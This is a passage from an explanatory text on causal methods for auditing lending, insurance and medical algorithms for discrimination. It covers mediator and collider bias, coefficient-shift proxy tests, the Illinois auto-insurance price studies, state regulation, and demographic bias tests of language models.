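If staff treated members of group 0 as group 1, their approval rate would fall by 31 points, from 62% to 31%. The other 12 points come from background, and reversing the arrow between A and S moves them to another row.

The split also depends on which group the auditor starts from. Members of group 1 lose 19 points to the staff's overrides, not 31, because the system approves fewer of them. An auditor who starts from group 1 would report a direct part of 19 points and attribute the other 24 to background. The direct share of the gap is 44% on this calculation and 72% on the other, so an auditor who reports a single percentage should state which group it describes.

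None of these counterfactual decisions appears in the data. To calculate the direct part, the auditor has to assume that no unrecorded variable is a common cause of any two among the attribute, the mediators and the decision. If Z is the set of confounders, the formula is then

direct = Σ_{z,m} [P(D | A = 1, z, m) − P(D | A = 0, z, m)] × P(m | A = 0, z) × P(z | A = 0)

The auditor needs to sort the variables into confounders and mediators, but doesn't need to know the arrows inside each set.

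Plečko, Secombe and colleagues (2025), in *An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity*, applied the decomposition to deaths in intensive care. They compared non-Indigenous and Indigenous patients across about a million admissions in Australia, and white and African American patients across about 39,000 admissions at a Boston hospital. The calculation is the same for deaths as for decisions. The figures are percentage-point differences in mortality, majority minus minority.

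| | Australia | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious (age, sex and, in Australia only, socioeconomic status) | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Indirect (chronic health, diagnosis, severity of illness) | −2.7 | −1.3 |
| Direct | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Observed difference | −0.4 | 0.8 |

The observed differences in death rate have opposite signs in the two places, but each part of the difference has the same sign in both. Minority patients were younger, which lowered their death rate, but they also arrived in worse health, which raised it.

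The 1.8 points are the net effect of two differences that partly cancel. Indigenous patients were 13.6 years younger on average, which reduced their risk, but their lower socioeconomic status increased it. The figure therefore does not measure socioeconomic background. Plečko and colleagues treated socioeconomic status as a confounder because ethnicity may not cause it. If past discrimination made Indigenous families poorer, socioeconomic status is a mediator. With the same data, reclassifying it would probably make the spurious part larger than 1.8 and the indirect part more negative than −2.7.

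The direct part seems to show that minority patients survive better than otherwise similar majority patients. Plečko and colleagues suspect this comes from differences in who is admitted to intensive care. Indigenous patients were almost three times as likely to be admitted for medical reasons, perhaps because poor access to primary care let preventable conditions get worse. They may therefore have been less ill on average than other patients in the same unit. If so, the "direct effect" reflects selection into the sample and doesn't show how hospitals treated patients.

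Rajamanickam (2026), in *Decomposing Discrimination*, analysed 89,465 mortgage applications in New York State and found a racial gap of 7.9 percentage points in refusal rates. About 6 points of the gap (77%) ran through financial variables such as the debt-to-income ratio, and nearly 2 points (23%) were direct. Rajamanickam calls the direct figure a lower bound, even if unrecorded causes such as inherited wealth affect both an applicant's finances and the lender's decision.

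That claim looks mistaken. The financial variables are colliders between race and inherited wealth, so comparing applicants with the same finances opens a path from race to the decision through wealth. The proof assumes that race is unrelated to causes such as wealth among all applicants, but this would have to hold among applicants with the same finances. The true direct part could therefore be larger or smaller than 23%.

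Auditors should decompose the decision as well as the risk score behind it. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, give the example of an employer that used to hire 49% of women and 51% of men. A model trained on those records, with a cut-off at 50%, would hire no women and every man. They split the gap in decisions along each causal path into the part already present in the score and the part the cut-off adds. For the lender, average predicted risk is 13.6% in group 1 and 11.4% in group 0, so the scores account for about 2 points of the 24-point gap and the cut-off adds the other 22.

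### Where adjustment goes wrong

Adjusting for a mediator removes part of the effect under study, which *Causal Bias Quantification for Continuous Treatments* (2021) calls overcontrol bias. Suppose the flagged band does add 4 points to the risk of default, but only because car insurance costs more there and residents fall behind on their bills. An auditor who adjusts for background and overdue bills will find no effect. Adding a mediator shrinks the weight on postcode just as adding a confounder does, so the auditor can't detect the mistake from that change alone.

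Colliders are harder to spot. In *Assessing Classifier Fairness with Collider Bias*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2020) describe a model that predicts salaries from race, education and suburb. Among six equally educated people, it predicts a high salary for two of the three white people and one of the three black people. It predicts a high salary for everyone in one suburb and a low salary for everyone in the other, so the racial gap disappears among people from the same suburb. Xu and colleagues argue that the suburb is a collider, because race and salary both influence where people live, and that holding it fixed hides the discrimination.

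Their graph describes real salaries better than it describes the model. The model takes the suburb as an input, so in a graph of the deployed system the suburb affects the prediction and is a mediator, like the lender's postcode. On both graphs, an auditor who wants to know whether race affects the prediction through any causal path should not hold the suburb fixed. Xu and colleagues' rule for measuring a direct effect is to adjust for every direct cause of the outcome and none of the outcome's effects, which requires the auditor to know all the direct causes.

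Socioeconomic variables can be colliders too. When Binkytė and colleagues conditioned on poverty or unemployment in US crime data, or on economic status in the Dutch census, the measured disparity reversed and seemed to show discrimination against the privileged group. In their graph, race and violence both affect poverty. Someone who thinks poverty causes violence would instead call poverty a mediator. The reversed figure would then estimate the part of race's effect on violence that doesn't go through poverty.

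An auditor can also condition on a collider by using only the files of approved borrowers. *A roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases* (2025) calls this Type I selection bias. The lender in the earlier example approves anyone who either lives outside the flagged band or has spent five years in the same job. Suppose half of every group has that job record. Low-background applicants default at a rate of 10% with the record and 30% without it, and high-background applicants at 2% and 8%, so the averages remain 20% and 5%.

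| | Flagged band | Outside the band |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, low background | 200 borrowers, 20 defaults (10%) | 100 borrowers, 20 defaults (20%) |
| Approved, high background | 50 borrowers, 1 default (2%) | 400 borrowers, 20 defaults (5%) |
| All approved | 8.4% | 8% |
| Adjusted for background | 6% | 12.5% |

Adjusting the rates for the backgrounds of all 1,000 applicants makes it look as if living in the flagged band reduces default by 6.5 points, when it has no effect. The unadjusted comparison happens to be nearly right, so adjusting makes the estimate worse, even though background is a real confounder and the lender recorded it perfectly.

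### Crude categories and missing overlap

Even among all applicants, "low background" may be too broad a category. The lender's totals would be exactly the same if the low-background group consisted of two subgroups:

| | Flagged band | Outside the band |
|---|---|---|
| Poorest | 300 applicants, 72 defaults (24%) | 50 applicants, 14 defaults (28%) |
| Other low-background | 100 applicants, 8 defaults (8%) | 50 applicants, 6 defaults (12%) |
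| All low-background | 400 applicants, 80 defaults (20%) | 100 applicants, 20 defaults (20%) |

In this version, living in the flagged band lowers the risk of default by 4 points in both subgroups, perhaps because rents are cheaper there. The band also contains more of the poorest applicants, and the two differences cancel. More often, crude categories probably leave some of the spurious difference in place, so an irrelevant input still seems to matter. An auditor can check for this by repeating the adjustment with finer categories and seeing whether the answer changes.

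Finer categories can also leave too few people in some groups. The adjustment formula uses the default rate for every combination of background and postcode band, so each combination must contain people, a requirement called overlap. If only 5 of the 500 high-background applicants lived in the flagged band, one more default among them would raise their rate by 20 points and the adjusted rate for the band by 10. If none lived there, the data would contain no rate to use. A regression would still produce an estimate, but only by assuming that background has the same effect in both bands. The auditor could instead compare low-background applicants alone, which answers a narrower question without that assumption.

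The lender's own rule removes overlap because, once it is running, nobody in the flagged band gets a loan. New repayment data therefore come only from the other band, where about 8% of approved borrowers default. However much of these data the lender collects, it can't learn from them how people in the flagged band would have repaid, so it can't tell whether the rule was mistaken or has become out of date.

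The lender could approve a random tenth of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. That would mean 50 extra loans and 8 or 9 expected defaults. The adjusted difference between the bands would have a standard error of about 5 points, which is too large to distinguish no effect from one of 9 points. The lender would have to continue for several years or approve a larger share. Loans made before the rule may be a cheaper source of data, provided the auditor knows how the loan officers chose whom to approve.

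### Averaging background out of the model

Once an auditor has found that an input only signals background, the lender can correct the model by averaging its predictions over both backgrounds, as described earlier. Insurance researchers call the result a discrimination-free price. Zhang, Liu and Shi (2026), in *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes*, set out three ways of pricing a risk, which look like this if background is the sensitive attribute:

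| Price | Formula | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | E[Y \| X, S] | 20% or 5%, by background | 20% or 5%, by background |
| Unawareness | Σ_s E[Y \| X, s] × P(s \| X) | 17% | 8% |
| Discrimination-free | Σ_s E[Y \| X, s] × P*(s) | 12.5% | 12.5% |

A model that leaves out background produces the unawareness price, which implicitly uses the postcode to predict each person's background. The discrimination-free price replaces that prediction with a single distribution of backgrounds, P*, for everyone. If P* is the distribution among all applicants, this is the adjustment formula, and the postcode no longer affects the price in this example. If the band itself added 4 points to the risk, the corrected prices would be 16.5% and 12.5%, which preserves the 4-point difference.

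The lender could choose another P*, such as one that treats everyone as if they came from a high background. The predicted risk would then be 5%, so the lender would expect 50 defaults but get 125.

Someone has to know each person's background to fit such a model, but it need not be the lender. Zhang and colleagues propose that a trusted third party hold the sensitive attribute, fit a model for each group, and send back the fitted models and the prices, so the lender would not need to know which group anyone belongs to.

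Correcting the model makes its predictions less accurate. Their mean squared error rises by about 2%, from 0.107 with the postcode to 0.109 without it. The difference in defaults is larger. When the lender uses postcodes to choose who gets 500 loans, 40 default. The corrected model predicts the same 12.5% risk for everyone, so the lender would have to choose at random, and about 62 of the 500 loans would default. All of the lost accuracy came from using postcode as a sign of background, so the lender can't keep it without penalising people for their background. With a cut-off of 10%, the corrected model would refuse every applicant. The lender would have to raise the cut-off or find inputs that predict default among people of the same background.

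The result also depends on which attribute the lender averages out. Zhang and colleagues cite Côté and colleagues (2025), among others, for the distinction between direct discrimination, where a sensitive attribute itself affects the price, and indirect discrimination, where other inputs act as proxies for it. In this research, the sensitive attribute is usually something like gender or ethnicity. If the lender averaged out ethnicity instead of background, predicted risk would be 16.5% in the flagged band and 8.5% outside it. The lender would refuse and approve the same people as before, 38% of one group and 62% of the other, and its price would meet the definition of discrimination-free.

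## Testing the system by changing its inputs

Adjustment relies on existing records, but an auditor can often test the last step, from input to decision, by experiment, because the auditor can change the postcode on an application without anyone having to move. The auditor submits the same profile twice with one field changed and compares the decisions. Since the auditor chooses the value of that field, the applicant's background can't have influenced it, and there is no back-door path to block.

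Suppose the lender lets an auditor resubmit all 1,000 applications:

| Change to each application | Decisions that change |
|---|---|
| Switch the postcode band | 1,000 (500 refusals become approvals, 500 approvals become refusals) |
| State a different background, same postcode | 0 |

The auditor can therefore correctly conclude that the lender's decisions depend on postcode and make no direct use of background. Approval is still 20% for low-background applicants and 80% for high-background ones. To reproduce that 60-point difference, the auditor would have to change the postcodes along with the backgrounds, putting 80% of the low-background profiles in the flagged band and 20% of the high-background ones. Those percentages come from knowing who lives where, and no number of test applications will supply them. The experiment also doesn't show why postcode predicts default. Changing the postcode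 would reverse every decision in the same way if living in the flagged band did cause people to miss payments.

The result can also depend on which applicant's profile the auditor tests. The earlier variant of the lender's rule approves anyone who lives outside the flagged band or has spent five years in the same job. Changing the postcode therefore has no effect for an applicant who has spent five years in the same job, and an auditor who tested only that applicant would wrongly conclude that the lender ignores postcodes.

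The result can also depend on which field the auditor thinks to change. Michigan barred car insurers from using ZIP codes (US postcodes), credit scores and several other facts to set prices, but The Markup's *Michigan's Fair and Reasonable Reforms Allowed Car Insurers to Charge More* (2024) reported that insurers could still charge more in Black neighbourhoods. One critic of the law told the outlet that campaigners had meant "zip code" only as a metaphor for discriminatory pricing by territory. If an insurer works out a territory from the street address, changing the ZIP code alone might not change the quote.

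Researchers ran paired tests on people long before they ran them on software. *Testing discrimination in practice* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2023) describes a study in which 38 testers, following a script and wearing similar clothes, bargained for cars at about 150 US dealerships. Black men received final offers about $1,100 higher than white men did. Barocas and colleagues regard most such studies as tests of blindness, which check whether a decision-maker directly uses a sensitive attribute. In the CV experiments mentioned earlier, both CVs in each pair had the same neighbourhood, so the comparison excluded any penalty for living in a poor area. Barocas and colleagues think this design probably underestimates how much irrelevant characteristics affect callbacks.

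They also describe an experiment that changes the decision procedure and leaves the people as they are. For example, a journal might hide authors' names from referees to see whether it accepts more papers by women. The auditor could similarly remove the postcode field from the lender's model and rescore everyone. Postcode is the model's only input, so without it the model would refuse everyone, and the gap between backgrounds would fall from 60 points to zero. This measures what the postcode field contributes to the gap, but the auditor needs a record of each applicant's background to calculate it.

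### One driver, 34 insurers

ProPublica's *How We Examined Racial Discrimination in Auto Insurance Prices* compares quotes for the same fictional driver across ZIP codes. She is a 30-year-old teacher with excellent credit and no accidents who drives a 2016 Toyota Camry about 13,000 miles a year. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, bought the quotes from a data company and compared them with a measure of local risk from state insurance regulators. In Illinois, this measure was the liability claims that insurers paid in 2012–2014 divided by the number of insured cars. In that state, 33 of 34 companies charged over 10% more on average in mostly minority ZIP codes than in white ones with similar risk.

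*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) reanalysed the Illinois quotes, which cover 923 ZIP codes. In 104 of these, at least half the residents were not white. The average premium in those ZIP codes was $482, about 35% more than the $356 average elsewhere, but the measured risk was only about 12% higher.

They first tested conditional demographic parity, the requirement that prices be equal on average across groups once the auditor has accounted for accepted risk factors. For each company they fitted

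log(premium) = μ + βA + γ log(area risk) + ψ(Chicago) + r

where A is 1 for a majority-minority ZIP code, Chicago is 1 inside the city, and r is whatever the equation fails to fit. The ratio of prices between the two kinds of ZIP code is e^β. It ranged from 1.09 to 1.43, which Huang and Hooker translate into $34 to $158 more a year. They used the overall average premium of $370 for this conversion, so the figures show what each percentage would mean at that price and not what each company's own customers pay.

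An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that there is no gap. A company with few records can pass because the test is too weak to detect anything, and one with millions of records can fail over a trivial difference. Huang and Hooker use an equivalence test, which starts from the opposite assumption, that the gap is at least as large as some tolerance. The auditor fixes the tolerance in advance and calculates a 90% confidence interval for the gap:

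| Verdict | Confidence interval |
|---|---|
| Pass | Entirely inside the tolerance |
| Fail | Entirely outside it |
| Insufficient information | Partly inside and partly outside |

The same rule would suit the lender's claim that living in the flagged band does not affect default. After adjustment for background, the estimated difference was zero with a standard error of about 2.5 points, giving an interval of about −4.1 to 4.1. The claim passes with a tolerance of 5 points, but with a tolerance of 3 the verdict is insufficient information. At that tolerance, the lender would need nearly 6,000 applicants for an 80% chance of passing, even if the true difference is zero.

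To pass Huang and Hooker's test, an insurer needed a price gap below 5% of the average premium ($18.51) and a ratio between 0.80 and 1.25. All 34 companies failed because even the smallest gap was about 9%. Judged by the confidence intervals for the ratio alone, 17 would have passed, 9 would have failed and 8 would have had insufficient information. If regulators adopted the method, their choice of tolerance would therefore determine many of the results.

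The control for Chicago also affects what the gap means. A 1972 law requires each insurer to charge one price for bodily injury cover throughout the city, and ProPublica found gaps above 10% within Chicago at only eight companies. State Farm's prices in the riskier minority ZIP codes were 19% higher than in comparable white ones across the state, but about equal within the city. Most of its 25% gap in Huang and Hooker's regression presumably comes from outside Chicago, where the regression may be comparing suburbs with mostly minority residents to small towns. These places could differ in many ways that the regression leaves out.

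### The insurers' objection

James Lynch, then chief actuary of the Insurance Information Institute, an industry body, argued that ProPublica had not compared like with like. The price is for one driver, but the risk measure averages everyone who insures a car in the area. Lynch (2017), in *I.I.I.: Why ProPublica Auto Insurance Report Is Inaccurate, Unfair and Irresponsible*, gives an example in which people who drive a lot cost $200 a year to insure and people who drive a little cost $100:

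| | Everyone drives a lot | Minority area, everyone drives a little |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims | $200 | $100 |
| Price for someone who drives a lot | $200 | $200 |
| Price divided by average claims | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The insurer treats the two areas identically, yet the ratio is twice as high in the minority area. Insurance Journal (2017) reported that the insurance regulators of Illinois and California had also criticised the study.

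The objection also applies to Huang and Hooker, who used the same risk measure. If two ZIP codes have the same average claims but people drive less in one, each mile there must cost more to insure, and a teacher who drives 13,000 miles should pay more there. Socioeconomic background could produce this pattern, since poorer people may drive less. They may also buy policies with lower limits, so that the same accident leads to a smaller payout. The Illinois claims data were not adjusted for policy limits, which Lynch also criticized.

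Barry and Charpentier recount that plaintiffs in the 1980s used mileage as an argument against US insurers. The plaintiffs argued that women had cheaper claims because they drove less, and that companies should price by mileage instead of gender.

In a reply that The Beachwood Reporter republished, ProPublica said it had repeated the analysis for more than 40 driver profiles, with similar results. This doesn't answer the main objection, because every profile was compared with the same area averages. ProPublica had better evidence on a narrower point, that a company's own claims might differ from the state's figures. Replacing the state's figures with internal losses that the insurer Nationwide disclosed in a California filing raised the gap at a Nationwide subsidiary from 14% to 21%. This evidence covers one company in another state, and its internal losses would still be averages over all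 its drivers.

The industry later produced its own figures. *Rating Automobile Insurance* (Lynch, 2021), a presentation to state legislators, compared minority neighbourhoods with others, apparently by the share of premiums that insurers paid back in claims. In Chicago the figure was 55.0% in minority neighbourhoods and 53.8% elsewhere, and in the rest of Illinois it was 57.2% and 58.5%. If that reading is right, minority neighbourhoods as a whole got about the same value for money as others. This comparison does match premiums and claims for the same people. But it comes from a trade association, and it pools drivers of every kind, so careful drivers in minority areas could still be paying too much while riskier ones there pay too little.

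Huang and Hooker acknowledge that the industry contested the risk measure, and they present the Illinois results as an illustration of their method. They list further limits: the data describe ZIP codes rather than people, the minority label comes from the census, the claims are several years older than the quotes, and perhaps no one paid the quoted prices. Settling whether similar drivers in the two kinds of area cost insurers the same would require insurers' individual policy records.

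### Testing for a proxy with a coefficient shift

Huang and Hooker's other test is for proxy discrimination. The auditor fits two regressions to the prices (P), one without the protected attribute and one with it:

P = μ + φW + γX + ε

P = μ′ + φ′W + κA + γ′X + ε′

W is the suspected proxy and X is the set of accepted risk factors. As in the FTC's study of insurance scores, a change in W's weight when the attribute is added to the model is evidence that W is a proxy. Huang and Hooker flag W when this change, φ − φ′, is statistically significant and exceeds 10% of φ, a threshold they chose themselves. In their analysis, W was the measure of area risk, the only suitable variable in the public data.

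Whether the shift is significant depends on its variance:

Var(φ̂ − φ̂′) = Var(φ̂) + Var(φ̂′) − 2Cov(φ̂, φ̂′)

According to Huang and Hooker, standard practice treats the two estimates as independent and drops the covariance term. But both regressions use the same prices, so the two estimates move together and most of their variation cancels. Including the covariance made the standard error of the shift 92% smaller on average. For one company, Metropolitan Property & Casualty, it fell from 0.0245 to 0.0021, and the test statistic rose from 1.34 to 15.73, where values above 1.645 are significant. The number of companies with significant shifts rose from 0 to 34, and 16 of those also exceeded the 10% threshold.

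Huang and Hooker attribute the error to pricing algorithms being deterministic, meaning that the same profile always gets the same quote. So r is the part of the pricing formula that a simple equation can't capture, and the usual standard errors are wrong because they treat it as random noise. This matters for the parity test, where the corrected standard errors were between 0.69 and 1.78 times the usual ones, although no verdict changed. Determinism seems to explain the proxy result less well. Two regressions on the same data give correlated estimates even if the prices are random, so leaving out the covariance is a mistake either way.

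The 34 significant shifts also add little to the 34 failures in the parity test. By the formula for omitted variable bias, the shift equals κd, where d is the weight on area risk in a regression that predicts the minority label. All the companies quoted for the same ZIP codes, so d is the same for each of them, about 0.09 on the published figures. And κ is just β, the minority gap from the first test. The size of φ then determines much of who gets flagged (the values of φ here are worked out from the published shifts):

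| Company | Minority gap per year | Weight on area risk, φ | Shift as a share of φ | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Property & Casualty | $158 | 0.26 | 12.5% | Yes |
| Farmers Automobile | $127 | 0.12 | 22.2% | Yes |
| Metropolitan Group | $120 | 0.28 | 9.3% | No |
| Geico Indemnity | $70 | 0.16 | 10.2% | Yes |
| USAA Casualty | $35 | 0.07 | 11.5% | Yes |
| Garrison | $34 | 0.10 | 7.8% | No |

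USAA Casualty is flagged with a gap of $35 because its prices barely respond to area risk, so a small shift is a large share of φ. Metropolitan Group is not flagged, even though its gap is $120. The flags therefore do not reliably identify which insurers charge minority areas the most.

### Proxy or neighbourhood income

Huang and Hooker's regressions contain no measure of income, so the minority label may be picking up the effect of living in a poor area. The lending example shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose ethnicity affects background, as in the earlier table with 350 low-background applicants in group 1 and 150 in group 0, and the auditor applies the same test to default:

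| Variables in the regression | Weight on postcode | Weight on ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| Postcode | 9.0 points | – |
| Postcode and ethnicity | 8.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Postcode and background | 0 | – |
| Postcode, background and ethnicity | 0 | 0 |

Adding ethnicity cuts the weight on postcode by 11%, enough to flag postcode under the 10% rule. Yet among people of the same background, ethnicity makes no difference to default. Once both regressions include background, adding ethnicity doesn't change the weight on postcode. The figures would be identical if A were political belief instead of ethnicity and background influenced belief, so the auditor would call postcode a proxy for politics.

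Without income data, an auditor therefore can't tell whether a coefficient shift comes from a proxy for ethnicity or from confounding by income. ProPublica could have checked this for Illinois, because it had the median household income of each ZIP code. (It calculated that premiums came to 11% of household income in majority-minority ZIP codes and 5% in mostly white ones.) If adding income to both regressions made the shift disappear, neighbourhood income would be a likely explanation. That still might not clear the insurers, since past exclusion may be why those neighbourhoods are poor. If the shift remained, differences in wealth could still account for it.

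A second problem arises when the auditor models the system's own output instead of the outcome. The FTC looked for shifts in a model of insurance claims, whereas Huang and Hooker use prices. In a regression of the lender's decisions on postcode, living in the flagged band lowers approval by 100 percentage points. Adding ethnicity leaves that effect unchanged, so the shift is zero, even though approval differs by 24 points between the groups. The shift is zero for any deterministic system that does not use ethnicity, provided the regression includes all the system's inputs in the right form. If a regression of such a system's prices does show a shift, the regression omits an input or includes one in the wrong form.

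Lynch says that insurers do not collect information on race or income or use it to set rates. If so, the Illinois shifts come from missing inputs or a badly fitting equation. On average, the parity regressions explained 44% of the variation in quotes for an identical driver. The rest presumably reflects how each company divides the state into territories, and Huang and Hooker accept that these divisions could explain part of the gap. An auditor may be able to look up the territories. ORCAA, a firm that audits algorithms, used publicly available rate plans from Illinois insurers to identify the factors by which they multiply the premium. With the full plan, an auditor can calculate what a ZIP code adds to the price without a regression. The auditor would still have to show whether the territories follow risk, income or ethnicity.

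### What Colorado and New York ask of insurers

Colorado has gone furthest towards requiring such tests, but has not finished doing so. Colorado General Assembly's *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021) forbids insurers to use outside data or algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, ethnic origin, religion, sex, disability and several other characteristics, which do not include income or family background.

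The Colorado Division of Insurance's 2023 *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx* would require life insurers to estimate each applicant's race from their name and address, then compare approval rates and premiums between racial groups. An insurer could control for policy type and size, age, gender and tobacco use. If a group's approval rate differed by at least 5 percentage points and the difference was statistically significant, or if its premiums were at least 5% higher, the insurer would run a coefficient-shift test on all its variables. Any outside data source whose weight changed when the insurer added race to the model would count as unfairly discriminatory, and the insurer would have to fix it.

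The draft sets no minimum for the change. In real data, weights almost never stay exactly the same, so nearly every outside variable would fail. A rule like this would have flagged all 34 Illinois companies without any correction to the standard errors. The lender, on the other hand, would fail the first stage with its 24-point gap and then find no variable to blame, because the weight on postcode does not move. (The draft prescribes logistic regression for approvals, which would not even produce a finite weight here, since postcode predicts the decision perfectly.)

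The draft treats income differently in its two stages. The first stage does not allow insurers to control for income, so a racial gap due to income counts. In the second stage, both regressions include the income applicants state on the form as a traditional factor, which would reduce the confounding described above. Data on home ownership and education from outside sources are among the variables being tested.

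Colorado has not adopted the draft. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) is in force, and it extended earlier duties on life insurers to car and health insurers from October 2025. They must keep an inventory of their models and outside data, put the board or one of its committees in charge of oversight, and have procedures to detect and correct unfair discrimination by race. They must also describe their quantitative testing, but the regulator has not yet written the requirements for the tests themselves.

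In October 2025, the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* excused life insurers from describing any tests in that year's report, but required them to do so in later reports. According to *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, a summary by the compliance firm ResourcePro, a June 2026 version extended the waiver to car and health insurers and removed its end date. The waiver now lasts until the regulator adopts testing standards.

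New York's Department of Financial Services proposed guidance for insurers in January 2024 and finalized it that July. As Huang and Hooker describe the proposal, insurers should show that their variables do not act as proxies for protected classes and identify which variables drive differences in outcomes. The proposal suggests several measures, including the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by another's. But it doesn't specify whether insurers should calculate them before or after controlling for legitimate risk factors. For the lender, the ratio is 38 ÷ 62, or 0.61, well below the 0.80 commonly used as a warning sign in US employment law. Among applicants of the same background, it is 1. An insurer that can choose between these calculations has considerable control over the result.

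### Language models

A language model can accept a written description of a person, so an auditor can include the person's income or housing and see whether the answer changes. The auditor can learn less about the effect of background by testing the lender's system this way, because that system has no input for such facts.

*Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (Omar et al., 2025, *Nature Medicine*) tested nine models on 1,000 emergency department cases, half real and half synthetic. Each case appeared in 32 versions with the same clinical details, 31 with a social or demographic label and one without. The models recommended advanced scans such as CT and MRI more often for patients labelled as high-income, and often recommended only basic tests or none for those labelled as low- or middle-income. For patients labelled as homeless, Black or LGBTQIA+,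 the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the size of these differences may be out of date.

Because the researchers kept the clinical details fixed and chose the labels, the differences in the recommendations are causal effects of the labels. Medical judgement is needed to decide whether each difference is a fault. A doctor might reasonably keep a homeless patient in hospital longer because recovery is harder on the street, but it is difficult to think of a clinical reason for scanning rich people more. Omar and colleagues therefore compared the models' recommendations with doctors' judgements as well as with those for the unlabelled cases, and found that clinical reasoning did not support differences of this size.

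Language models also violate the assumption behind Huang and Hooker's standard errors, because the models' output is usually partly random. If a model recommends a scan for a patient in half of its responses, two identical submissions will get different recommendations half the time. An auditor has to submit each version many times, and should include pairs of identical inputs to measure how much disagreement is due to chance.

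The effect of changing an address is harder to interpret than the effect of changing a stated income. The model may associate a street or district with poverty, an ethnic group, or a long journey to hospital, and any of these could alter its advice. Stating the same income in both versions would probably weaken the association with poverty, but it would not remove the others. Any remaining difference in the advice could still reflect family wealth or anything else the model associates with the area.

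## What the data cannot show when background is unrecorded

Few lenders ask about an applicant's childhood. If the lender in the example had no record of background, its files would hold only four numbers about postcode and default:

| | Defaulted | Repaid |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged band | 85 | 415 |
| Outside the band | 40 | 460 |

The default rates are still 17% and 8%, but the auditor has no background variable to adjust for.

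### Two models that fit the same table

In the example as told so far, background explains the whole gap:

X ← S → Y

Someone else might say that the neighbourhood itself is to blame. Work near the flagged postcodes is scarcer and less secure, so anyone who lives there has a 17% chance of default and anyone who lives elsewhere has an 8% chance, whatever their childhood was like:

X → local work → Y

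| | Background model | Local-work model |
|---|---|---|
| Default among people seen in the band | 17% | 17% |
| Default among people seen outside it | 8% | 8% |
| Default if everyone lived in the band | 12.5% | 17% |
| Default if everyone lived outside it | 12.5% | 8% |
| Defaults among the band's 500 residents if they all moved out | 85 | 40 |

Both models match the files exactly, and they would still match with a million applicants. Any mixture of the two would also match, such as one in which background accounts for 5 points and local work for 4. *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Khademi, Lee and colleagues, 2019) makes the general point that observational data alone can neither verify nor contradict the assumption of no hidden confounding.

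Both models give the same predictions for people who stay where they are, so a lender that only wants to predict default can ignore the disagreement. But the disagreement matters to a city deciding whether to pay for the 500 residents to move, because moving them would prevent 45 defaults under one model and none under the other.

Evidence from other studies may make one model more plausible. Mhasawade and Chunara cite a study of patients who had been in hospital with sepsis. Those from poor neighbourhoods had a higher risk of readmission than patients from richer neighbourhoods with all the same individual risk factors. This supports an effect of place, at least in medicine, though a list of medical risk factors can easily leave out wealth. In the study of American credit records by Bakker and colleagues, however, an adult's current location seemed to matter little.

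### Bounds that need no further assumptions

Every applicant has two possible outcomes, one if they live in the flagged band and one if they live outside it. The files show only one of them. For the 500 people in the band, the auditor knows that 17% default there. For the other 500, the rate if they lived in the band could be anything from 0% to 100%. So

P(Y | do(X = flagged)) lies between 0.5 × 17% + 0.5 × 0% = 8.5% and 0.5 × 17% + 0.5 × 100% = 58.5%

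P(Y | do(X = not flagged)) lies between 0.5 × 8% + 0.5 × 0% = 4% and 0.5 × 8% + 0.5 × 100% = 54%

The effect of living in the band is the difference between these two rates, so it lies between 8.5 − 54 = −45.5 points and 58.5 − 4 = 54.5 points.

The upper bound is the effect if the band caused default in everyone whose record allows it, which is the 85 residents who defaulted and the 460 outsiders who repaid, or 545 people in 1,000. The lower bound is the effect if the band prevented default in the other 455, whose records allow that instead. Every applicant falls into one of these two groups, so bounds of this kind are always 100 points wide and always include zero, however many applicants there are.

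Assumptions about direction greatly narrow the range of possible effects. If living in the band never prevents a default, the effect can't be below zero. If the band's residents are also at least as likely to default as other applicants would be if they lived in the same place, then at most 17% of all applicants would default if they all lived in the band, and at least 8% would if they all lived outside it. The effect therefore can't be above 9 points. The background model and the local-work model are the two ends of this range. But neither assumption is safe. Cheaper rent in the band could prevent some defaults, as in the earlier version with two low-background subgroups.

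### What the auditor still knows

When background is unrecorded, the auditor can still report the default rates in the two bands and, if the lender records ethnicity, the 24-point gap in approval. Resubmitting applications with the other postcode band would also show that the postcode determines every decision.

Huang and Hooker were in the same position in Illinois. Quotes there were higher in minority areas relative to the measured risk, whatever the reason.

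### Adjusting for an imperfect measure

An auditor who lacks background can look for something that stands in for it, such as a survey answer about parents' jobs. Suppose the lender obtains a measure that is right for 80% of applicants of each background, and its mistakes are unrelated to postcode and default. In the flagged band it correctly marks 320 of the 400 low-background applicants as low, and wrongly marks 20 of the 100 high-background ones as low. Doing the same for the other groups gives

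| | Flagged band | Outside the band | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured as low | 340 applicants, 65 defaults (19.1%) | 160 applicants, 20 defaults (12.5%) | 6.6 points |
| Measured as high | 160 applicants, 20 defaults (12.5%) | 340 applicants, 20 defaults (5.9%) | 6.6 points |
| Adjusted for the measure | 15.8% | 9.2% | 6.6 points |

Adjustment only lowers the gap from 9 points to 6.6, although the true effect is zero. Among people the measure marks as having a low background, 94% in the flagged band actually have one, compared with 50% outside it, so the comparison still mixes backgrounds.

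Binkytė and colleagues call this measurement bias and give a formula for it in linear models. When background, the supposed cause and the proxy all have the same variance, as they do here, it is

bias = pq(1 − r²) ÷ (1 − p²r²)

where p is the effect of background on the supposed cause, q its effect on the outcome and r its effect on the proxy. For the lender, p is 0.6 and q is 0.15. The measure marks 80% of low-background applicants as low but only 20% of high-background ones, so r is also 0.6. The result is 0.09 × 0.64 ÷ 0.8704, or 6.6 points. Other levels of accuracy give

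| People the measure gets right | Gap left after adjustment |
|---|---|
| 50% (a coin toss) | 9.0 points |
| 80% | 6.6 points |
| 90% | 4.2 points |
| 95% | 2.4 points |
| 99% | 0.5 points |

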